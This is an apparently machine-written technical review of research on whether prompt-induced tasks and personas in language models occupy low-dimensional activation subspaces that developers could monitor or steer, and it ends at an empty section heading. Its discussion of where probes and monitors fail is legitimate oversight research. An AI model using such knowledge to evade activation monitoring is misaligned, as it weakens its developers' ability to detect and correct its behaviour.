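# Whether behaviour set up by a prompt occupies low-dimensional activation subspaces that can be monitored

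## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using numbers called weights that are fixed after training. The same model can behave very differently depending on its prompt. A few worked examples in the prompt can set it a new task, which researchers call in-context learning. An instruction can make it put brevity ahead of completeness. A system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's first message, can give it a character to play. The prompt changes only the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its answer, and leaves the weights as they were. Researchers have asked whether a prompted task, value or character amounts to movement along a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. If so, a developer could monitor or counteract that movement while the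 model runs.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen 3 32B, a chat model whose weights Alibaba has released, 240 questions, including "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" They asked the questions with no system prompt, then again under system prompts for 275 characters, including a jester and an editor. The weights and the wording of the questions stayed the same, but the model's activations differed. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Subtracting the average activation over the default replies (those given without a system prompt) from the average over the jester's replies gives a vector that points from the default towards the jester. This vector reflects differences in word choice as well as character.

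Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers through which every token passes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these models in terms of a residual stream, an activation vector for each token that every layer updates. A layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and an addition stays unless a later layer cancels it. Attention layers also copy information from one token's stream into the streams of later tokens, which is how an instruction at the start of the context affects the reply. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

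Applying the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream changes the stream's individual coordinates but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same, so researchers look for directions instead of coordinates. A direction is a fixed list of numbers v, and the position of an activation h along it is the weighted sum v·h. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some fixed directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

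Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to find a candidate subspace. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the variance along each is written λ.

### Reading activations and changing them

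A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model yes/no science questions followed by "yes" or "no" and recorded the activation at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept the rest for testing. Such a probe consists of one direction in activation space and a threshold.

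The other tools, steering and ablation, change the activations. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activation h while the model generates text, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the part of h that lies in a subspace, giving h − Ph, where P is the projection onto that subspace. A milder version sets that part to its average value instead of zero.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with some activations overwritten by the saved ones, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Patching can also be limited to one subspace. If h₁ comes from the Louvre run, h₂ comes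 from the Colosseum run, and P projects onto the subspace, then h₂ + P(h₁ − h₂) replaces only the part of h₂ in that subspace. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats subspace patching as the general case, because patching a single neuron is patching a subspace aligned with that neuron.

Copying activations from the jester run into the plain run tests whether they are enough to produce the jester behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activations that were replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If two parts of a model can each produce the behaviour alone, overwriting one of them changes nothing, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it plays no role. If the behaviour needs both parts, copying only one into the plain run won't produce it,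 even though that part is necessary.

### Four claims

The claim that prompted behaviour occupies a low-dimensional subspace that a developer can monitor combines four claims, any of which can be false even if the other three are true.

One claim in the question is that the representation is compact, meaning that most of the change a prompt makes to the activations lies along a few directions. A successful linear probe is not evidence for this, because it outputs a single number however many directions the model uses.

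Another is that the representation is causal, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on it. Here too a probe's success proves little. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* notes that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, and that even a property it does decode may play no part in the model's prediction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe decodes with what affects the model's answer in a case of prompted behaviour. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true/false questions wrongly, and took a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of entries from a large dictionary of directions. They ranked the entries once by alignment with the probe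 and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 entries, where chance would give fewer than one.

Ablating entries that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random sets flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues derived the rankings from half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap between the first two figures narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Part of the gap is also due to how the entries were selected, since those on both lists had already passed a test of influence on the output. Still, most of the entries this probe weighted heavily were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to.

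*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a linear readout recovered the truth of a statement perfectly, but small steering doses along the same direction had no consistent dose-dependent effect on the answers. This null result is weak evidence because the doses were at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation, and the model was already giving no truthful answers in that condition, so the test could only have detected an increase in truthful answers.

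Interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching a subspace can change behaviour even though the model does not normally use that subspace for that behaviour. Suppose activations along one direction differ between two prompts but have no effect on the output, while a second, unrelated direction could affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching along the sum of the two directions uses the difference along the first to activate the second, which changes the output. The experimenter can then mistake a mechanism created by the patch for one the model normally uses.

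A direction must also be stable, which means it represents the same thing for new questions, later turns and other contexts. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers at the start of a conversation can reverse some turns later on questions about the conversation's topic.

The last claim is that reading the subspace gives a useful alarm at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Detecting that a model has moved away from its default persona is not enough. In Lu and colleagues' data, the characters "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from that default, yet the demon gives harmful answers more often. An alarm that measured only distance would treat them alike. If the behaviour is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber correct ones. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 contains the behaviour, a monitor that catches 90% of those and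 flags 1% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones in a million conversations.

An alarm can work even if the representation is neither compact nor causal. A probe can combine faint signals from hundreds of directions, and it can reliably detect a behaviour from a by-product that has no effect on that behaviour. Adjusting the behaviour requires a causal representation, because changing a by-product doesn't change the behaviour. Both uses need the representation to be stable, at least across the contexts in which the developer relies on them.

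### How many dimensions is "low"?

Compactness sounds like the easiest of the four to check: run PCA and count. But there are several ways of counting. The commonest, according to Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, is to take the smallest number of components whose variances add up to a chosen share of the total, typically 80, 90, 95 or 99%. Lu and colleagues used 70%. The participation ratio needs no threshold:

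PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

The participation ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and D if D directions have equal variance and the rest have none. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count. The rank counts every direction with any variance, so adding a direction with a tiny variance raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

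Now suppose PCA returns one component with a variance of 10 and 90 components with a variance of 1/9 each. The 90 small ones add up to 10, so the total variance is 20 and its square is 400. The sum of the squared variances is 100 + 90/81, or about 101.1. The participation ratio is therefore 400/101.1, just under 4. But reaching 70% of the variance, which is 14, takes 37 components, because the large one supplies 10 and it takes 36 small ones to supply the remaining 4.

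| Measure, applied to the same 91 variances | Result |
|---|---|
| Components needed for 50% of the variance | 1 |
| Participation ratio | about 4 |
| Effective rank (exponential of the entropy of the variance shares) | about 19 |
| Components needed for 70% | 37 |
| Components needed for 80% | 55 |
| Rank | 91 |

Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is N, the top N components will typically explain 70–80% of the variance. In this example the top four explain 52%. The rule fails here because much of the variance is spread across a long tail of small components, and squaring the variances nearly removes that tail from the participation ratio's denominator. Effective rank gives the tail more weight. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) also notes that the two measures often agree qualitatively but can diverge when the tail is heavy.

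"Low-dimensional" means little until the author names the measure, and the best choice depends on what the ninety small components represent. If they are noise, or reflect the topic of the replies rather than the character, then 4 is a fair description and even 1 might be. If they carry parts of the behaviour, a four-dimensional monitor misses those parts, and ablating four dimensions leaves them in place. PCA cannot distinguish these cases, because variance measures how much activations move along a direction, not how much the output depends on it.

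A single number also can't describe the shape of the cloud. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two clouds, one with variances 7, 7, 1 and the other with variances 9, 3, 3. Both have a participation ratio of 25/11, about 2.27, but the first is close to a flat disc and the second is stretched along one axis. The measured dimension also depends on sample size. Ten averaged activations, once centred, can span at most nine dimensions whatever the model is doing, and Chun and colleagues show that the ordinary estimate of the participation ratio is badly biased for small samples.

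### Flat subspaces and curved manifolds

All the measures in the table count flat directions. Activations may instead lie on a manifold, a surface that can curve, though neuroscientists often use the word for flat subspaces too. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the manifold. The embedding dimension is the number of flat directions needed to contain the manifold. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, and an embedding dimension of two, because it lies in a plane. Points spread evenly around the circle vary equally along both directions, so their participation ratio is 2. If the circle is bent out of its plane,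 its embedding dimension rises to three or more, but its intrinsic dimension is still one.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found such a curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues text of a fixed line width, it must track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the averages, which trace a twisting one-dimensional curve through those six dimensions. Replacing an activation's component in this subspace with the one for another count changed where the model broke the line, so the subspace is causally involved in line breaking. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a probe's high accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count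 along a straight line.

A curve can pass through meaningful points without being meaningful between them. The best-known circle in language models is formed by the days of the week, which lie around it in calendar order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Meta's Llama-3.1-8B around this circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and shifted quickly between days. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and steering along the circle hardly affected the hour that the model predicted for an event. The representation behaves like seven separate states arranged in a ring. Similarly, if a curve is fitted through the activations for a dozen prompted characters, the point halfway between two characters may not correspond to a recognisable blend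 of them.

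## What theory predicts about the number of dimensions

The number of dimensions that a prompt's effect on the activations should occupy depends partly on how much the tasks being compared have in common. Researchers have worked out this relationship exactly for simplified models of in-context learning. Neuroscientists have also derived an upper limit on the number of dimensions an experiment can find, which can be low even when the system is capable of far more.

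### Regression on a few coordinates

The usual simplified model of in-context learning is linear regression. Each example in the prompt pairs an input x, a list of d numbers, with an output y = w·x. The weights w define the task, and the learner has to infer them from the examples before it can answer for a new input. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, add the assumption that tasks differ from one another in only a few respects. They write

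w = Uβ

where the r columns of U are directions at right angles to each other, β is a list of r numbers, and r is much smaller than d. All tasks in the family share U, and only β changes between them. The output then depends on the input only through r "concept coordinates", z = Uᵀx. The other d − r coordinates, t, have no bearing on the answer, but a learner that doesn't know U has no way of telling this in advance.

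Tang and colleagues use ridge regression as a stand-in for the transformer, since earlier theoretical work had found that transformers can implement predictors of this kind. Ridge regression picks the weights that fit the examples best, with a small penalty on large weights. Its prediction splits exactly into two parts:

prediction = z·β̂ + Δ(x)

The first part is what ridge regression would predict from the r concept coordinates alone. The second part, called leakage, comes from weight that the fit places on irrelevant coordinates.

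For example, suppose that inputs have two coordinates and the true rule is y = 3x₁, so only the first coordinate matters. The prompt contains one example, x = (1, 1) with y = 3. This example doesn't determine which coordinate produced the 3, so ridge regression with a negligible penalty divides the weight equally, giving (1.5, 1.5). For a new input (2, 0), the concept part is 6, which is correct, but the leakage is −3, so the prediction is 3. Adding a second example, (1, −1) with y = 3, removes the leakage, because the irrelevant coordinate changes sign while the output stays the same.

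The theorem limits the size of both errors. With n examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ K₁√L / n

|Δ(x)| ≤ K₂ (‖t‖ + R‖z‖/√n) · R√(L/n)

Here L is r plus a term that grows slowly as δ shrinks, R is roughly the square root of the total variance of the irrelevant coordinates, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. The error in the prediction is at most ‖z‖ times the first quantity plus the second.

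The bound on β̂ doesn't contain d, so estimating the task is no harder with 4,096 input coordinates than with 50 if r is the same. But the leakage bound does depend on d, through R. If every irrelevant coordinate has a variance of one, R and ‖t‖ are both about √(d − r), and the leakage bound grows roughly in proportion to d − r. It also shrinks more slowly with the number of examples, as 1/√n rather than 1/n. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that ridge regression on the full input remains sensitive to d unless something limits the variance of the irrelevant coordinates. A learner given U in advance would have no leakage.

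These bounds hold for Gaussian inputs whose concept coordinates are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones. If they are correlated, with strength at most ρ, the leakage bound gains terms proportional to ρ that do not shrink with more examples in the prompt. Real prompts probably do have such correlations; for example, requests for a formal tone tend to come with formal subject matter. The proof also assumes noiseless outputs and examples that vary along all r directions, which requires at least r examples. Noise of standard deviation σ adds an error of about σ√(r/n) to the estimate of β, and can add more to the leakage.

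The theorem assumes that r is small, so it cannot tell us how many dimensions a real family of tasks has. It also does not model a transformer. U is a set of directions in the input, whereas a monitor would read directions in the residual stream, and a network could estimate r numbers and then store them along a curve or spread over many directions. Tang and colleagues therefore hypothesise that at some layer the activation is a linear image of β̂ plus a remainder with little direct effect on the output. They tested this by patching, and report that 68 to 73 directions in Llama-3-8B account for most of the effect they could recover.

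### How much one vector can carry

Related theory concerns a single activation. If a prompt reads "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", the activation at the last arrow is called a task vector. Copying it onto the arrow of a prompt with no examples, such as "big →", often makes the model carry out the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that the copied vector works like one example, formed as a weighted sum of the examples in the original prompt.

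They derived this from transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that omits the usual softmax step. In the standard regression setting, the best single layer of this kind predicts outputs by multiplying the new input by a matrix proportional to

W′ = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Each term turns any input into a multiple of one example's output. With n sufficiently varied examples, the sum has rank n (up to the size of the inputs and outputs), so its outputs can vary in n independent directions. A task vector replaces the examples with a single blended example, x̄ = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ and ȳ = c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ. The matrix becomes ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one, so every output is a multiple of ȳ.

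A rank-one matrix cannot perform most tasks that need mappings in both directions, such as changing "a" to "A" and "B" to "b" in the same prompt. Suppose a rank-one matrix W maps x to y and y back to x. Both are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line and y = kx for some number k. Applying W again gives x = Wy = kWx = k²x, so k is 1 or −1. W can therefore swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

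Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The task vector reached 91% accuracy on converting letters to upper case and 99% on the reverse, but only 55% when the prompt mixed the two. The full set of examples gave 100% in all three cases. The exceptions were copying letters, where the task vector reached 98%, and producing antonyms, where it reached 73%. Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the cases y = x and y = −x. Some mixed tasks were hard even with the full set of examples. Accuracy on translation between English and French fell from over 80% in each direction to 54% when the directions were mixed.

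The results support a limit on what one vector can carry, but they are weaker evidence that the limit is rank one. A rank-one matrix couldn't capitalise the alphabet, because its outputs for all 26 letters would lie on one line. The model's weights must already contain the mapping from each letter to its capital, and the task vector selects that mapping. This suggests a simpler explanation for the failures, that a single vector selects one relation for the whole prompt. That explanation predicts the same exceptions without any claim about rank, because "copy" and "opposite" are each one relation that works in both directions, whereas "upper case" and "lower case" are two relations.

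Dong and colleagues also placed a separate vector on every arrow of a prompt that still contained examples. In Llama-13B with four examples, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks only slightly, from 70.4% to 72.5%. Still, if a rule depends on information at several tokens, a monitor that reads only the last one may miss part of it. The conjecture also limits how many dimensions an experimenter can find, because all the task vectors formed by reweighting the same n examples lie in a subspace of at most n dimensions, no matter how many tasks the model could perform.

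### Where the shared directions come from

Tang and colleagues assume the subspace in their model. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, derive it from the training tasks. They also study linear regression, with one layer of linear attention, but their training tasks come from several groups. The weights w of each group lie in their own low-dimensional subspace, and no training task mixes weights from two groups.

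It can still learn such mixtures from examples. Suppose U₁ and U₂ hold the directions of two groups of tasks, at right angles to each other, and the test tasks come from the subspace U₁cos θ + U₂sin θ. At θ = 0 the test tasks belong to the first group, and at 90° they belong to the second. Tasks at angles in between have zero probability of appearing in training. Kwon and colleagues proved that with very long prompts the error falls to σ², the variance of the noise, at every angle. The same holds for mixtures of more than two groups.

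Tasks outside the span of the training subspaces behave differently. If that span has q dimensions and the test subspace is tilted away from it by an angle θ, the error with very long prompts is

q sin²θ + σ²

With q = 10 and a tilt of 30°, the first term is 2.5. At 90° it is 10, which is as bad as answering zero every time. More examples don't reduce this term, because the trained layer discards the part of the task that lies outside the span.

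Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks with the GPT-2 architecture, trained from scratch on regression with 20 input coordinates and two groups of five-dimensional tasks. They also found it when they replaced linear functions with cosines and a family of polynomials. They call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning, but experiments on small networks trained only on such functions can't establish that. A large language model's training text contains so many tasks that the span may have a very large dimension, if the idea of a span applies at all.

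When two groups of tasks share some directions, the network learns the shared directions first and the others soon after. In an approximate calculation, the main stage of training is up to 17% shorter than when every task comes from one broad group. The reduction is largest when about 17% of each group's directions are shared.

If this theory carries over to language models, the number of dimensions available for prompted tasks depends on the variety of the training data, and new combinations of familiar tasks need no new directions. A dozen prompts sample only part of that space, so the dimension measured from them may be far below q.

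### A ceiling set by the experiment

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they recorded about a hundred neurons and found activity with fewer than ten dimensions. The low number might reflect how the brain works, or it might reflect how little the animal was doing. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, derived a ceiling that helps to separate these explanations. They call it neural task complexity, or NTC:

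NTC = C · (L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K) / (ℓ₁ × ℓ₂ × … × ℓ_K)

The task has K parameters, such as the time since a movement began and the direction of the movement. L is the range that a parameter covers in the experiment. The correlation length ℓ is how far the parameter has to change before the pattern of activity becomes appreciably different. L/ℓ is therefore roughly the number of distinguishable settings of that parameter. The constant C depends on how similarity falls off with distance, and is (2/π)^(K/2) if it follows a bell curve. If D is the participation ratio of the averaged activity and M is the number of recorded neurons, then

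D ≤ min(M, NTC)

One of the monkeys whose recordings Gao and colleagues analysed reached for targets in eight directions around a circle, and its average reach lasted 600 milliseconds. Its neural activity had a correlation length of 126 milliseconds in time and 1.82 radians in direction. This gives 600/126 ≈ 4.76 distinguishable times and, since a full circle is 2π radians, 2π/1.82 ≈ 3.45 distinguishable directions. Their product times 2/π gives a ceiling of 10.5 on the dimension, compared with 7.1 measured from 109 neurons. If the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones, recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in the motor cortex couldn't raise the measured dimension above 10.5.

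To prove the limit, Gao and colleagues calculate the participation ratio from how similar the activity patterns are for each pair of conditions. Similarity between different conditions enlarges the denominator and so lowers the ratio. They then remove or average out every similarity except the smooth resemblance between neighbouring conditions, and show that no step can lower the dimension. The final dimension is therefore the highest possible for activity with that smoothness, and a random smooth surface with no other structure reaches it.

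The ceiling divides experiments into three cases:

- If D is close to M and well below NTC, the experimenter may need to record more neurons.
- If D is close to NTC and well below M, the task is too simple, or the activity too smooth, to produce more dimensions.
- If D is well below both, something else about the system is keeping the dimension low.

The dimension can be well below both the number of neurons and the ceiling. Gao and colleagues simulated a circuit of 400 neurons for 800 time steps. The correlation length was 7.8 steps, so the ceiling was about 102 (800 / 7.8), but the activity had a dimension of only 40 because the connections amplified some patterns much more than others.

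NTC depends on the recorded activity as well as the task, because the correlation lengths come from that activity. A brain area that barely distinguished one direction from another would have a long correlation length and therefore a low upper limit on dimensionality. Its activity could reach that limit while carrying little information. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Surya Ganguli, the senior author, similarly attributes dimensionality to both the task's complexity and how the brain encodes the task.

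Adding a task parameter can sharply raise the upper bound on the number of dimensions. Gao and colleagues estimated a neural task complexity (NTC) of 25.4 for reaches to points on a sphere, which need a second angle, using the average correlation lengths from two monkeys.

### When a low count is informative

Prompts are usually separate conditions rather than points along a smooth range. For P separate conditions, Gao and colleagues' ceiling on the number of dimensions is P, or P − 1 after centring, because P average activations can span no more than that. In language models, the number of recorded units, M, is rarely the limit, since a researcher can read every coordinate of the residual stream. The number and variety of the prompts matter much more.

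A useful comparison is the dimension that P unrelated activations would have. For random patterns with equal variance in every coordinate, Gao and colleagues give

D_random = P / (1 + P/M)

With 100 conditions and 100 neurons, this is 50, so a measured dimension of 50 would not be evidence of structure. Residual streams usually vary much more along some directions than others. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances approximately replaces M with the participation ratio of the distribution the patterns come from. The table shows the effect for activations of 4,096 numbers, first with equal variances and then with a participation ratio of 50.

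| Number of prompts | Ceiling | Unrelated activations, equal variances | Unrelated activations, participation ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12.0 | 9.7 |
| 34 | 34 | 33.7 | 20.2 |
| 275 | 275 | 258 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 804 | 48 |

A low participation ratio is evidence that a model represents characters compactly only if it is lower than the ratio for the same number of unrelated prompts. Suppose a study of 275 characters finds a participation ratio of 42, far below the ceiling. If activations in that layer have a participation ratio of 50 for any varied set of text, 275 unrelated prompts would give the same result, and the ratio would describe the layer rather than anything particular to characters.

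A count well below both comparisons is evidence of structure in how the model represents the prompts. For example, suppose 60 system prompts combine four tones, five professions and three levels of detail in every possible way. Their average activations could span 59 dimensions after centring. If the model represented each tone, profession and level of detail by adding its own vector, regardless of the other two properties, the averages would span only 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Finding nine dimensions would be evidence of that additive structure and would give a developer reason to expect a monitor fitted to some of the combinations to work on the rest.

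The ceiling also helps to interpret the 68 to 73 directions that Tang and colleagues found. Their prompts covered 34 relations, such as country to capital, and one average activation per relation could span at most 34 dimensions. Their subspace is larger because they built it from individual queries. They paired each query's activation with the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the correct answer, and kept enough directions to capture 98% of the squared covariation between the two. This procedure can return as many directions as there are different first tokens among the answers, so the subspace can include directions for particular answers, such as Paris or Rome, as well as for the relation. In a second experiment, the prompts set only one of two rules, translating from English into French or into Spanish, and the same procedure returned 92 directions, although one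 is enough to separate two rules.

Tang and colleagues tested how stable their dimension count was. It fell from 69 to about 61 as they used more data to estimate the subspace, and stayed between 68 and 74 as they varied the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12. They did not vary the number of relations in either test. A count that levelled off as they added relations and new answers would suggest a compact representation shared across tasks. If the count kept rising, the figure of 68 to 73 would mostly reflect the choice of 34 relations.

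## Transplant experiments on tasks taught by examples

Worked examples are the simplest way to give a language model a new task. Researchers have studied them mostly by copying activations from a run whose prompt contains the examples into a run whose prompt doesn't, then checking whether the model can now do the task.

### One vector for one task

When a model reads a few examples and then a new word, it has to work out the rule and apply it. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) try to separate these two steps. For antonyms, one of their 18 tasks, they run the model on a prompt such as "hot → cold, up → down, fast →" and save the activation at the final arrow after one of the middle layers. This activation is the task vector. They then run the model on "big →", replace the activation at its arrow with the task vector at the same layer, and let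 the remaining layers run as usual. If the model answers "small", the task vector has carried over the rule and not the answer, because the first prompt asked about a dummy word, "fast".

Across seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, the patched runs kept around 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term "task vector" from researchers who had coined it for changes to a model's weights.

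They also tested whether a model relies on this vector when it can still see the examples. They gave it examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. When the examples put verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model's accuracy on the "-ing" task was 95%. For two other pairs of conflicting tasks, accuracy on the vector's task was 77% and 78%. The layers after the patch therefore mostly use the vector rather than the examples.

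Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the same kind of information to particular attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. Todd and colleagues had noticed that they could average GPT-J's activations over many antonym prompts, add the result at layer 12 of a run without examples, and get correct antonyms 24.3% of the time. They then built a more effective vector in five steps:

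1. They ran GPT-J on antonym prompts that it answered correctly, and averaged the output of each of its 448 heads at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples so that the pairs no longer followed a rule, and ran the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the correct antonym measured that head's influence.
3. They repeated this for every head and for many other tasks, and kept the ten heads with the greatest average influence.
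4. They added together those ten heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
5. They added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at layer 9 of 28.

Over six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples, while average activations raised it only to 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, where Todd and colleagues used 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only the queries the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym of x 2.4% of the time on its own and 52.7% of the time with the vector.

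A function vector is a single direction, so the representation of any one task is as compact as possible, but the vectors for many tasks may together span many dimensions. Todd and colleagues studied more than 40 tasks, and 40 vectors can span 40 dimensions. The small number of heads doesn't rule this out, because each head in GPT-J can write in up to 256 directions. Hendel and colleagues replaced the whole activation, which shows where the task information is but not how many dimensions it occupies. A developer could monitor one vector to detect a known task, but detecting tasks that nobody listed in advance would require a small subspace that many tasks share.

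### 73 directions out of 4,096

Tang and colleagues looked for a shared subspace because their theory of regression on a few coordinates led them to expect one. They gave Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as country → capital, and then a query. They compared this clean run with a corrupted run in which they shuffled the answers. They also call the corrupted baseline "zero-shot", so some runs may have had no examples. At layer 30 of 32, they replaced only the part of the corrupted run's activation that lay in their subspace. They repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task, where the corrupted run's examples consistently translated into Spanish but the correct answer was in French.

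| Accuracy | Llama-3-8B, 34 relations | Qwen2.5-7B, relations | Llama-3-8B, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, no patch | 40.0% | 32.5% | about 0% |
| Clean run | 66.0% | 57.0% | 73.0% |
| Whole activation patched | 65.5% | 57.0% | 52.6% |
| Only the subspace patched | 60.5% | 53.0% | 29.6% |
| Everything except the subspace patched | 40.0% | 21.0% | 0.7% |
| Dimension of the subspace | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |

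On the 34 relations, corrupting the examples lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 26 percentage points. The 73 directions recovered 20.5 of those points, or 78.8%, and the other 4,023 directions recovered none. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subspace recovered 83.7% of the loss. The translation subspace was larger but recovered only 40.5%.

Tang and colleagues then swapped relations. An entity such as France has both a capital and an official language, so they could patch activations from a run about one relation into a run about the other. Replacing the whole activation made Llama-3-8B switch to the other relation's answer in 76% of cases in one direction and 64% in the other. They also compared three subspaces of equal dimension. Patching the learned subspace switched the answer in 58.8% of cases, compared with 3.3% for a subspace fitted to an unrelated task and 2.3% for a random subspace. With no patch,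 the rate was 2.5%.

The random subspace is a weak control. On average, 70 random directions out of 4,096 hold about 1.7% of a vector's squared length, so patching them barely changes the activation and was likely to have little effect. Tang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adding random noise of the same length either inside or outside the subspace. At about twice the length of the activation, noise inside the subspace cut accuracy to just over 20%, while noise outside it left accuracy at around two-thirds. The size of the change therefore doesn't explain why the directions in the subspace matter more than others.

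The subspace's directions may matter because they hold the answer rather than the rule. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to the vectors that the model uses to output the correct answers, and layer 30 is almost at the end of the network. The clean and corrupted runs also use the same question, so a patch that carried only "Paris" would restore the correct answer just as well as one that carried "give the capital". The relation swap has the same weakness, because both runs are about the same entity. This explanation also fits the poor result for the subspace from an unrelated task, since a subspace fitted to other answers would lack directions for these.

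Hendel and colleagues avoided the problem with their dummy word, and the same idea would work here. If a patch from a run about Egypt made the model answer "Tokyo" when asked about Japan, the subspace would be carrying the relation, whereas an answer of "Cairo" would mean it was carrying the answer itself. Tang and colleagues don't report this test.

The layers at which patching works also suggest that the answer makes up much of what they moved. Their whole-activation patches had almost no effect up to layer 14, and the effect rose steeply only after layer 21. A representation of a rule should help earlier, while the model still has layers left to apply it. Task vectors work best at intermediate layers, and Todd and colleagues found that function vectors lose most of their effect when added late, which suggests that later layers have to act on them. The comparison is rough because the models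 and patches were different.

Some evidence does favour the rule. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts for five relations in three formats, measured how the examples shifted the activation, and scored how well the shifts clustered, on a scale from −1 to 1. Inside the subspace, the score was about zero for clustering by format and 0.411 for clustering by relation, compared with 0.112 by relation in the full activation. Prompts with different answers therefore lie close together if they share a relation, but the answers to one relation are also similar kinds of word, such as names of capitals.

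The finding that the other 4,023 directions restore nothing also depends on the test. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues measured how examples change the activation and added parts of that change to a run without examples. With twelve examples, the part inside the subspace gave about 66% accuracy and the part outside it gave 58%, compared with 75% for the full model. With a single example, the outside part gave only 39%, so it carries more useful information with more examples.

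For monitoring, the layer where the subspace appears matters as much as its size. In the middle layers, whole-activation swaps began to work before subspace swaps did. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the activations contain the task information before the model concentrates it in a few directions. A monitor at layer 30 could detect a compact signal, but only just before the model produced its next token, so it would give little more warning than reading the output.

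### A shared subspace with over a thousand dimensions

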